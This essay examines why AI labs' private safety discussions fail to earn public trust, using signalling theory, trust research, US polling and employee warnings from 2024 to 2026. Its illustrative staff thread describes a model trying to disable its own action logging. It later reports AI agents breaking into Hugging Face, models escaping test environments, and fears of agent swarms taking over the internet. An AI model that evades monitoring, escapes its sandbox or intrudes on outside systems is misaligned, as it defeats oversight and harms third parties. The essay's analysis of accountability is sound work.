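# Why informal safety deliberation inside AI labs fails to earn public trust

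## What private safety discussion is and why outsiders cannot judge it

Many employees of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind think the artificial intelligence systems their companies build are dangerous or could become so. They often argue about this in chat channels, memos, internal reviews and private meetings, over questions such as whether a new model could help someone break into a power grid, whether the tests for that are any good, and whether the company is moving too fast. Some of these arguments change what a company does. The public sees almost none of them, and in the United States most people surveyed have little confidence in the companies.

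An outsider learns very little from hearing that a company's staff worry about safety, because a company whose staff had never thought about it would say the same. This can look unfair from inside a company whose staff do worry and get no credit for it. Philosophers, economists and management researchers had worked on this problem for decades before anyone applied their work to AI. Their work also helps to distinguish whether a practice makes the public trust a company more from whether it makes the company safer, two questions that people tend to confuse.

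### A thread about a training run

Imagine an ordinary case in which a company is partway through training a new model. An engineer posts in a staff channel that the latest version tried to switch off the software that logs its actions during a test. A colleague replies that the test was bad and the model was probably just clearing disk space. Someone else wants to stop training for a week to build a better test, but another person points out that a week of idle computers costs millions of dollars. A manager writes "good discussion, let's keep going and look again at the next checkpoint," meaning the next saved copy of the half-trained model. Eleven people add a thumbs-up, and training continues.

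That thread is informal safety deliberation, which is discussion of risk among a company's own staff that leaves no public record, binds nobody and gives outsiders no way to check it. Nobody in the thread behaved badly, and the manager may well have been right. But suppose the finished model does some harm a year later, and a journalist asks who decided to continue and under what rule. There was no rule, and it is unclear whether there was even a decision, since the manager made a suggestion and nobody objected. Nobody was required to act on "look again" either.

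To decide the same question formally, the company would write down a rule before training began, such as stopping training if a model interferes with its own logging in more than 1% of test runs. A named person would apply the rule and answer for the result. The company would also record the test data, the decision and any objections.

Recording a decision formally doesn't make it public. A company can keep its signed records private, and then the public learns no more from them than from a chat thread, though a court or an inspector can at least ask for the records. Informal discussion is still useful, because people will share half-formed worries with a colleague that they would never put in a signed document, and sometimes those are the worries that matter. Such discussion may well make the company safer while doing nothing for its reputation.

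Companies publish some of what they know, mainly in system cards, which report a model's test results and the precautions around it. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains that when the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim break down, readers get a summary of the institution's judgement that they can only partly trace back to the decision record. Governments are not much better placed. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. It expected that their voluntary information-sharing with the US government would not be enough as transparency grows more expensive.

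### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gave a definition of trust that later organisational researchers adopted. As *The path(s) to employee trust in direct supervisor* (2016) quotes it, trust is a "willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", based on an expectation about what that party will do, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The last part matters most for AI companies. Someone who could read the staff thread and overrule the manager would not need trust, but everyone else has to decide whether to rely on a company they cannot supervise. The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes the same point in a lecture text on a University of Cambridge site, writing that "trust is needed precisely because all guarantees are incomplete".

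Mayer and colleagues kept trust, which is an attitude of the outsider, apart from trustworthiness, which depends on qualities of the party that the outsider is thinking of trusting. They named three such qualities:

- Ability is skill in the matter at hand. Could the engineers in the thread tell an attack on the logging software from a routine clean-up?
- Benevolence is concern for the other party's interests. Would the company give up a week of training to protect people who will never be its customers?
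- Integrity is holding to principles that the other party finds acceptable. Did anyone look again at the next checkpoint?

A company can have one of these without the others. It might, for example, employ excellent testers and ignore them. Test scores are the easiest thing to publish, but they are mostly evidence of ability, and much public suspicion of large companies concerns the other two.

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, Onora O'Neill objected to the habit of asking how to raise trust, because trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents wrongly mistrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children open to measles by refusing it. In another talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said the proper aim was "intelligently placed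 and intelligently refused trust". On this view, a company that became more popular without becoming more careful would have made matters worse. It also follows that even a good poll of attitudes cannot show whether a company deserves them.

O'Neill thought that finding out who is trustworthy is far harder than measuring trust, for a reason that "goes very deep": untrustworthy people have to hide the fact, since a fraud that anyone can spot fails at once. In daily life people get round this by dealing with the same newsagent or mechanic many times. They can't do that when an institution is opaque and its expertise is hard for outsiders to follow, so they need indirect evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation, in a form they can use.

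Systems of accountability, such as audits and inspections, are supposed to supply that evidence. O'Neill gave them two jobs, to push the people under scrutiny to behave well and to help everyone else decide whom to rely on, but said a system can do one without the other. Her example was the medical consent form. The doctor may be trustworthy and the form may protect the hospital from lawsuits, but a patient who cannot understand the form learns nothing from signing it. She also noted that polls generally reported falling trust over the same twenty or thirty years in which institutions added accountability measures. The correlation is loose, and she granted that real malpractice and incompetence explain part of the decline. Still, it is a reason to doubt that longer safety documents will by themselves increase public trust.

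### Cheap talk

If careless AI companies have to hide their carelessness, the obvious way is to talk like careful ones. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoff (Farrell and Rabin, 1996, *Cheap Talk*). In the case of AI companies, cheap talk is a statement that a careless company can make as easily as a careful one.

Farrell and Rabin stress that cheap talk can still be informative. They imagine a firm, Rayco, that wants to hire Sally for either a demanding job, which suits an able person, or an undemanding one, which suits a less able person. Rayco doesn't know how able she is. If Sally would be bored in the undemanding job when she is able, and miserable in the demanding job when she is not, she will tell the truth, and Rayco should believe her, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody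 monitors performance closely, Sally will want it and claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

The staff thread and the press release fit these two cases rather well. When the engineer tells colleagues that the model interfered with its logs, they have little reason to suspect a trick, because they mostly want what the engineer wants, which is to know what the model is doing. The engineer's word is enough to inform them. When the company tells the public that its engineers watch for this sort of behaviour, it is in Sally's second position, because it would like the public to believe this whether or not it is true. The same statement can therefore be good evidence for staff and almost no evidence for the public, even if nobody has lied.

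Most real situations lie between the extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982) model such situations in *Strategic Information Transmission*, where a sender knows a quantity and a receiver has to act on the sender's report. They proved that in equilibrium (when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone) the sender reports only which of several ranges the quantity falls in. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences grow more similar.

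In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally's true ability is *t*, and she wants the employer, Rayco, to believe it is slightly higher, at *t + b*. She can't credibly give an exact figure, because Rayco would discount it and she would inflate it to compensate. But if Rayco distinguishes only broad categories, such as "fair" and "excellent", claiming the higher one may exaggerate her ability so much that she gets a job she cannot do. In that case, she reports her category truthfully. As *b* grows, even these broad categories stop being informative.

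An AI company shares some of the public's interests, since no firm wants its model to cause a disaster. But it also wants customers and investors, and would usually prefer not to be regulated. Outsiders might therefore believe a company that says its new model is much more dangerous than the last one, since that admission does little to help it, but give very little weight to its claim that a risk is "low" rather than "moderate". Farrell and Rabin think ordinary listeners already reason this way. They start from the literal meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" When a company announces that it takes safety seriously, listeners can easily see a self-interested reason for saying so.

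### What makes a signal costly

In theory, a careful company can show that it is careful by doing something a careless company would not copy. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the conditions for this with a deliberately simple example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Any worker can buy education, but an amount *y* costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else.

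Reaching the threshold therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. The more productive worker will do it if *y\**/2 is less than 1, and the less productive worker will stay away if *y\** is more than 1. Both hold whenever *y\** lies between 1 and 2. At 1.5, for example, the productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, while the other would have to spend 1.5 to gain the same amount and doesn't bother. The employer's guess turns out to be right every time. For AI companies the separating condition reads:

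*cost to a careful firm < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless firm*

Spence called it a critical assumption that a signal costs less for those who have the hidden quality, so expense alone does not make a signal convincing. A fifty-million-dollar gift to a university ethics institute costs a careful firm the same as a careless one, so it shows only that the firm has the money. Letting an outside tester run whatever tests it likes and publish the results is a better signal, because a firm that has already done the safety work expects few surprises, while a firm that has skipped it may face damaging findings.

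Some (imaginary) numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that an outsider gives a 40% chance that a firm is careful. Careful firms always say "we take safety seriously", and careless firms say it 95% of the time. Then the firm says it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is careful becomes

0.40 × 1.00 / (0.40 × 1.00 + 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 0.41

The outsider has moved from 40% to about 41%. Repetition won't help much either, because a careless firm that has said it once can say it ten more times. (Silence would be damning, since in this example only careless firms are ever silent. That is presumably why one hears the sentence so often.)

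Now suppose that the firm takes some costly step, which careful firms take 60% of the time and careless firms 10%:

0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.80

The chance doubles, to 80%. If the firm doesn't take the step, the chance drops only to about 23%, because 40% of careful firms also decline, perhaps because they lack the money. The step changes the chance much more than the statement does because a careful firm is six times as likely as a careless one to take the step, but only 1.05 times as likely to make the statement.

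The step in this example sorted the firms without making any of them safer. Similarly, education in Spence's model doesn't make workers more productive, and a higher threshold only leaves the able ones worse off. A company could likewise prove its good intentions by burning money, without protecting anyone. Outside testing is more attractive because it might also find a problem.

### Four ways of paying

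The theory does not specify what the costs might be. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner addressed this question for AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without a political, reputational or monetary cost. They were mainly concerned with governments misreading one another, though one of their three case studies deals with companies releasing language models. They sort the signals into four kinds, which differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost.

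| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of later behaviour | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | None: the money is gone either way | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often bit by bit | None, provided that the sender keeps paying | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
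| Reducible costs | At the start | The sender recovers some of the cost by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Reducible costs, the least familiar kind, are incurred up front but offset if the signaler follows through. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, compares them to packing one's bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel, since someone who means to leave would have to pack anyway. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on understanding its models' inner workings recovers the money if it later uses that understanding, and has wasted it if it never meant to.

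Tying hands, or making a promise that would be damaging to break, is easy at the start. That makes it attractive but also fragile, because its strength depends on how much breaking the promise would hurt the company. The harm may be small if the company can rewrite the promise itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

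Giving up sales looks like stronger evidence of caution. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. It gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare. Forgoing a general release of one's most capable model presumably costs a lot. But a careless firm might also hold a model back, because it was costly to run or because "too dangerous to release" is good advertising. Outsiders can't see the lost revenue or the internal argument, so the decision should count as some evidence, though probably less than the six-to-one step in the example. CSET also warns that commercial actors may think about these costs differently from governments.

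The evidence on whether people respond to costly signals as the theory predicts comes mostly from international relations. Quek ran four online experiments, one for each kind of signal, with 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat had cost X (or would cost it) 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10. Then they rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry it out. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. The drop at 2 was not statistically significant, but a cost of 2 clearly did not make the threat more credible than a cost of 0. The same was true for tied hands and instalments, and with instalments even a cost of 10 did not raise the rating significantly above the rating at 0. Ratings rose at each step only with reducible costs, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

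For a company, this would mean that half-measures add no credibility unless they benefit the company when it follows through. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, gives some reassurance that such effects aren't limited to online volunteers. In its survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, both tied hands and sunk costs changed judgements of resolve. These experiments are still far removed from AI. An imaginary country threatening a war is trying to look determined, while an AI company is usually trying to look restrained. Quek's participants were also told exactly what the signal cost. And 54% of those who read about a costless threat in the sunk-cost experiment still found it credible, so people are evidently more willing to believe cheap talk than a strict reading of the theory would predict.

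### Claims that outsiders can check

A company can also make its statements about safety more credible by making claims that outsiders can test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which had 59 authors, several of them at OpenAI, is the best-known early proposal of this kind for AI. It came out in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, but later arguments about auditing AI companies cover much of the same ground.

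Brundage and colleagues complained that the ethics principles AI companies were then publishing in large numbers were not binding, and that outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company was following them. They compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technical practices that surround it, not because of its publicity campaigns about safety. They conceded in a footnote that recent crashes had shown these safeguards to be imperfect.

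*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed that developers make *verifiable claims*, meaning falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess using evidence and argument. "We discussed the risks at length" hardly qualifies, but "We ran this test on this version of the model on 3 March, and it interfered with its logs in two runs out of five hundred" does if someone outside the lab can access the model or the logs.

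The paper then made ten recommendations in three groups. The institutional ones were outside auditing, red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses), bounties for discovering bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about accidents. The software ones were audit trails, research on interpretability, and better tools for protecting privacy. The hardware ones were secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding so that academics could afford to check industry's results.

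If nobody can check a claim, a careless firm can lie at no cost. If outsiders can check it, the firm faces some chance *p* of exposure and a loss *L* if exposed, so lying costs it about *p × L* on average. The claim separates careful firms from careless ones when this cost is more than the benefit of being believed, and when honest proof costs a careful firm less than that benefit. If being believed is worth ten million dollars and exposure would cost fifty million, the chance of exposure has to be above one in five. If outsiders could check a claim but never do, *p* is zero and the claim is still cheap talk.

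*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) described the goal as a world in which AI developers can earn trust "if they are trustworthy". It acknowledged that much of the evidence has to stay private, for instance because it contains users' data. It proposed that an auditor examine the restricted material and then either vouch for the company's claims or publish an anonymised version of the material. That moves part of the problem onto the auditor, who must be independent enough for the public to believe.

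Avin and colleagues acknowledge that worries about developers' motives fall mostly outside what their mechanisms can address. An auditor with full access could confirm that the test in the staff thread took place, that the model interfered with its logs, and that somebody looked again at the next checkpoint. The auditor would find it much harder to establish whether the manager kept training because the evidence was weak or because a week's delay was expensive, which may be what the public most wants to know.

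## What surveys show about public trust in AI companies

Outsiders have to decide whether to rely on a company without being able to see its managers' motives. None of four surveys of Americans from late 2025 and 2026 found that a majority trust companies with AI. The non-partisan Pew Research Center (2026) ran one, Gallup (2026) ran another with Bentley University, and Anthropic (2026) hired the polling firm YouGov for a third. Laughlin (2026) reports figures from the fourth, by the polling company Morning Consult, in *The AI Trust Report*.

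| Survey | Dates | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feb 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% "not too much" or "none"; 25% "some"; 8% "quite a bit" or "a great deal" |
| Anthropic | Nov 1–Dec 11, 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
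| Gallup | May 4–11, 2026 | 3,270 US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| Laughlin | May 6, 2026 | 1,048 US adults | Whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly | "Cannot" beat "can" by 14 points |

### How low trust is

Some of the difference between the surveys comes from wording. Gallup counts "some" trust as trust, and grouping Pew's answers the same way would raise confidence from 8% to 33%. Gallup also asked about businesses in general, which include banks that use chatbots as well as AI developers such as OpenAI. In the same survey, only 41% trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, so some of the apparent distrust of AI is a general distrust of business.

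Anthropic's 15% is the lowest figure partly because its question was about power. Someone could think a company is careful and still want somebody else to make the decisions. The very large sample reduces the margin of error to 0.6 points but doesn't remove the effect of the wording. AI companies came last among the institutions listed, below the federal government (20%) and far below independent experts (43%). Anthropic has little reason to invent a finding that people distrust AI companies, although the finding does support its proposal for mandatory independent testing.

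The government does no better in most of these polls. In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 67% of respondents have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. People who want strict regulation can share this doubt about the government's ability. Laughlin also finds a lower net score for the federal government than for AI companies, at minus 28. Yet people seem able to think poorly of the government and still prefer it to a company judging itself. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, 49% said that the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies over safety, while only 16% would leave it to the companies.

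Trust has not fallen steadily. Pew got the same 59% in August 2024. Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI* reports that, in the Bentley-Gallup series, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose by 10 points between 2023 and 2025, to 31%. It then slipped to 27%. Most of the people who changed their minds in the last year may have been young. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust dropped from 30% to 20%. All of these surveys were done before an AI company employee resigned in September 2026, so they can't show whether the resignation affected trust.

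### Parties, companies and countries

Pew's overall figure stayed at 59% because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. A chart in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible brands, found the same split. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

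The presidency changed hands between those two readings, and Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. That can't fully explain the difference, because Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI fell from 41% to 35% in a year in Gallup's survey, although they remained the most trusting group. Republicans and Democrats were judging the same companies with the same safety records, so the gap between them probably has more to do with politics than with anything a safety team did.

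Anthropic ranked 15th in the Axios Harris poll, with a partisan gap of 1 point, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. It is hard to believe that many Americans were rewarding Anthropic for that refusal, because Laughlin found that around three quarters of them didn't know the company or had no opinion of it.

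Morning Consult also asks every day whether people trust particular brands to do the right thing. Across ten AI brands, the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it averaged 8.5 points in April 2026, down from about 12 the previous October. So Americans are mildly positive about the brands but negative about "AI companies". The two questions differ, and on average 58% of respondents had no view of a given brand, so neither figure is the true level of trust.

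Trust varies far more between countries than between American political parties. Laughlin reports a net trust in ChatGPT of 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom and 3 in Canada. The public can't see OpenAI's internal deliberations in any of these countries. People evidently can trust a company despite that, and secrecy alone doesn't explain why Americans and Canadians are so wary.

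Trust in regulators may partly explain how people view AI companies, since someone who trusts the regulator to catch a careless company has less need to form a view of the company itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, puts Americans' trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly at 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%.

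### Do people who know more trust more?

*Only 26% of Americans View AI Positively, and the Numbers Keep Dropping* (2026), an article on the AI tools website AI Productivity, states the much-repeated figure that 70% of people who call themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI don't trust companies to use it well. It concludes, "This isn't ignorance driving the backlash." The article gives the survey's sample size but not its date.

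Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that "nearly seven in 10" of the adults who rated themselves most knowledgeable about AI had little or no trust in how businesses in general use it, compared with 77% of all adults. The web survey covered 5,835 adults between April 29 and May 6, 2024. The most knowledgeable group made up 9% of the sample, or roughly 525 people, so its figure could easily be off by four points or more. This group was somewhat more trusting than everyone else, though most of its members were still distrustful.

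Researchers call the assumption that people distrust AI companies mainly because they lack information the deficit model. If that is right, distrust should fall as people learn more. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 40% in August 2024 to 48% in February 2026, and the share using chatbots rose from a third to a half (the question changed slightly), but distrust of companies stayed at 59%. In Gallup's surveys, however, self-described knowledge rose from 64% to 70% between 2024 and 2026, and trust in businesses also rose a little, even though it fell in the last year. These averages are a weak test of the deficit model because much else about AI changed over those two years.

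Anthropic found that people who use AI every day both at work and at home, about 6% of Americans, were more trusting of every institution on its list, including AI companies. But they may have been trusting before they started using AI, since they are disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and many adopt new technology early. They were also no less likely to want oversight, with 74% favouring government involvement in AI, compared with 71% overall.

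Trust also varies with income. Laughlin reports net trust in AI companies of plus 11 among people earning at least $100,000 and minus 22 among those earning under $50,000. Richer people may also know more about AI or use it more at work, so a link between knowledge and trust that isn't adjusted for income could simply reflect who expects to benefit from AI. Young adults use chatbots a lot, yet they trust businesses with AI least of any age group. Knowledge might raise trust slightly, but nothing in these polls suggests that explaining AI to a distrustful public would lead most people to trust the companies.

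### Who should test AI

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Most Americans appear to agree. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. The shares add up to more than 100% because many people wanted more than one kind of tester, so those who chose independent experts didn't necessarily want companies to stop testing.

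This preference existed before opinion of AI recently worsened, and it extends beyond the United States. A 2023 Deltapoll survey for the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked people in nine countries whether independent experts should test powerful AI. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. In the United States, the preference has support in both parties, while views of the companies are increasingly partisan. A University of Maryland survey found that 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems.

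Verasight got an even higher figure, with 89% supporting mandatory independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. However, respondents could only choose support or opposition, not say they were unsure. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, and let them give no opinion, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have one.

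Agreement also weakens when pollsters ask which outsiders people would trust. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 adults that the research organisation RAND ran in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". The next most popular answers were partnerships between countries and partnerships between government and business. A company that hires an outside tester will satisfy the general wish for independence, but the public may not have heard of the tester or may not trust it either.

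In Gallup's 2024 survey, 57% said that being transparent about how businesses use AI would do most to reduce their concerns, and no other action got more than 34%. In Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, an online poll of 1,000 adults on August 18, 2026, 55% said a slowdown in AI development would increase their trust in AI models. People are not always good at predicting what would change their minds, so experiments are also useful. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Ho varied the descriptions of AI companies that participants read and found that transparency and benevolence, which included seeking public feedback and acting on it, raised trust most. But a real company would first have to convince people that its description of itself was true.

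### What people distrust the companies about

None of these polls included a question about whether staff argue about safety in private, or whether knowing that they do would make any difference. The closest evidence comes from May 2026, when Morning Consult showed respondents a list of statements about AI companies. Laughlin reports that 24% agreed that the companies are innovative and their technology impressive, but only 13% that they sincerely want to limit the harm their products might do, and 12% that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. A third agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. Even the most popular compliment on the list got only 31%, so the 13% figure does not mean that the other 87% think the companies are insincere. Comparing the items is more informative, and shows that people credit the companies with ability more readily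 than with good intentions.

Much of the distrust may have little to do with the dangers that safety staff discuss. In Anthropic's survey, 64% worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation, while fewer worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminals or governments misusing it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. A company could publish in full an excellent internal debate about whether its model might help attack a power grid without reducing the distrust of someone who fears for their job.

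Many people use AI even though they distrust it. In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it not much or not at all. Asking a chatbot for a recipe involves far less vulnerability than letting a company decide whether a dangerous model is safe to release, because a user can look up a doubtful recipe but has no chance to check the company's decision. Still, distrust hurts the companies less than one might expect. Chatbot use in the United States kept growing while confidence in the companies stayed flat, so fear of losing customers may not push them very hard to be more open.

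The polls also don't show that trust is too low. If the companies don't deserve trust, Pew's 59% figure for distrust might be about right, or even too small. Pew's question also covers all US companies, so a respondent who trusts one developer and not another has to give a single answer for both. Judging each company separately would take evidence about how it behaves when safety conflicts with a deadline, and few respondents can have seen any.

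## Employees speaking out at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Employees see how their company behaves when safety conflicts with a deadline, and since 2024 some of them have told the public. The most widely read warning came in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and a senior colleague who still worked there publicly agreed with him. Within a week, the heads of rival labs called for slower development and President Trump called the danger a hoax. Millions of people learned that AI developers are afraid of what they are building, but there is little sign that this made anyone more willing to rely on them.

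### What staff could say in 2024

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and anyone who signed could not mention the promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised after the report, and the company released former staff from the terms. While the agreements lasted, outsiders could learn nothing from a former employee's silence, because contented people and worried people who wanted to keep their shares both stayed quiet.

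In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

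California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send regular updates to anyone who uses it. But these rules protect only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and they do not cover posts on social media. The best-known warning of 2026 came from a man who trained models and posted his complaint directly on X, so he probably could not have relied on these protections.

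### September 8 to 14, 2026

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. News reports differ on when he resigned and when his colleague replied. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement to a Monday, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the reply a day later. According to the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs, Coxon's first post went up at 5:04 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, September 8, and the reply went up 83 minutes later.

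"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they expected every rival to be less careful. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on it, though, as Stanciuc points out, he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

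Other posts in the thread were about private discussion. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) quotes Coxon's charge that company leaders "express fear privately" and choose calmer words when they talk to the press. Coxon also thought that the decisive stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Slack is workplace chat software, so he was objecting to making such a decision through informal safety deliberation, however sincere the participants might be.

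Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here." (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) He added that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was making a sincere effort but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, posted later that night in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

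Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Newton (2026) notes in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Hubinger had already been giving warnings similar to Coxon's for years, including in a 2022 talk. In a survey of machine learning researchers that year, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of it.

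paddo thinks people listened this time because serving staff confirmed what Coxon said. When Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, resigned in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post reached only about 6 million views. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, gives more weight to the summer's events. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models had also escaped their test environments and got into outside organisations. Both explanations are plausible, and the view counts can't be used to tell which is right, because Hubinger had backed Coxon within an hour and a half.

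On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies had to slow how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and speed limits, and that governments negotiate with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

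The other companies responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Eastern time, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction "correct" at 7 p.m., adding that "the details need working through". The four companies had endorsed something milder than the possible pause described in some coverage, since Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

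The endorsements were social media posts, and none of them specified a speed. In an interview released the same day as his endorsement, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), another Associated Press story, reports that he also promised to admit outside evaluators.

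### The hostile replies

That night, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law made them. If they refused, he wrote, it would be clear their appeal was "another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, and a psyop is a covert campaign to manipulate opinion. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was coordinated.

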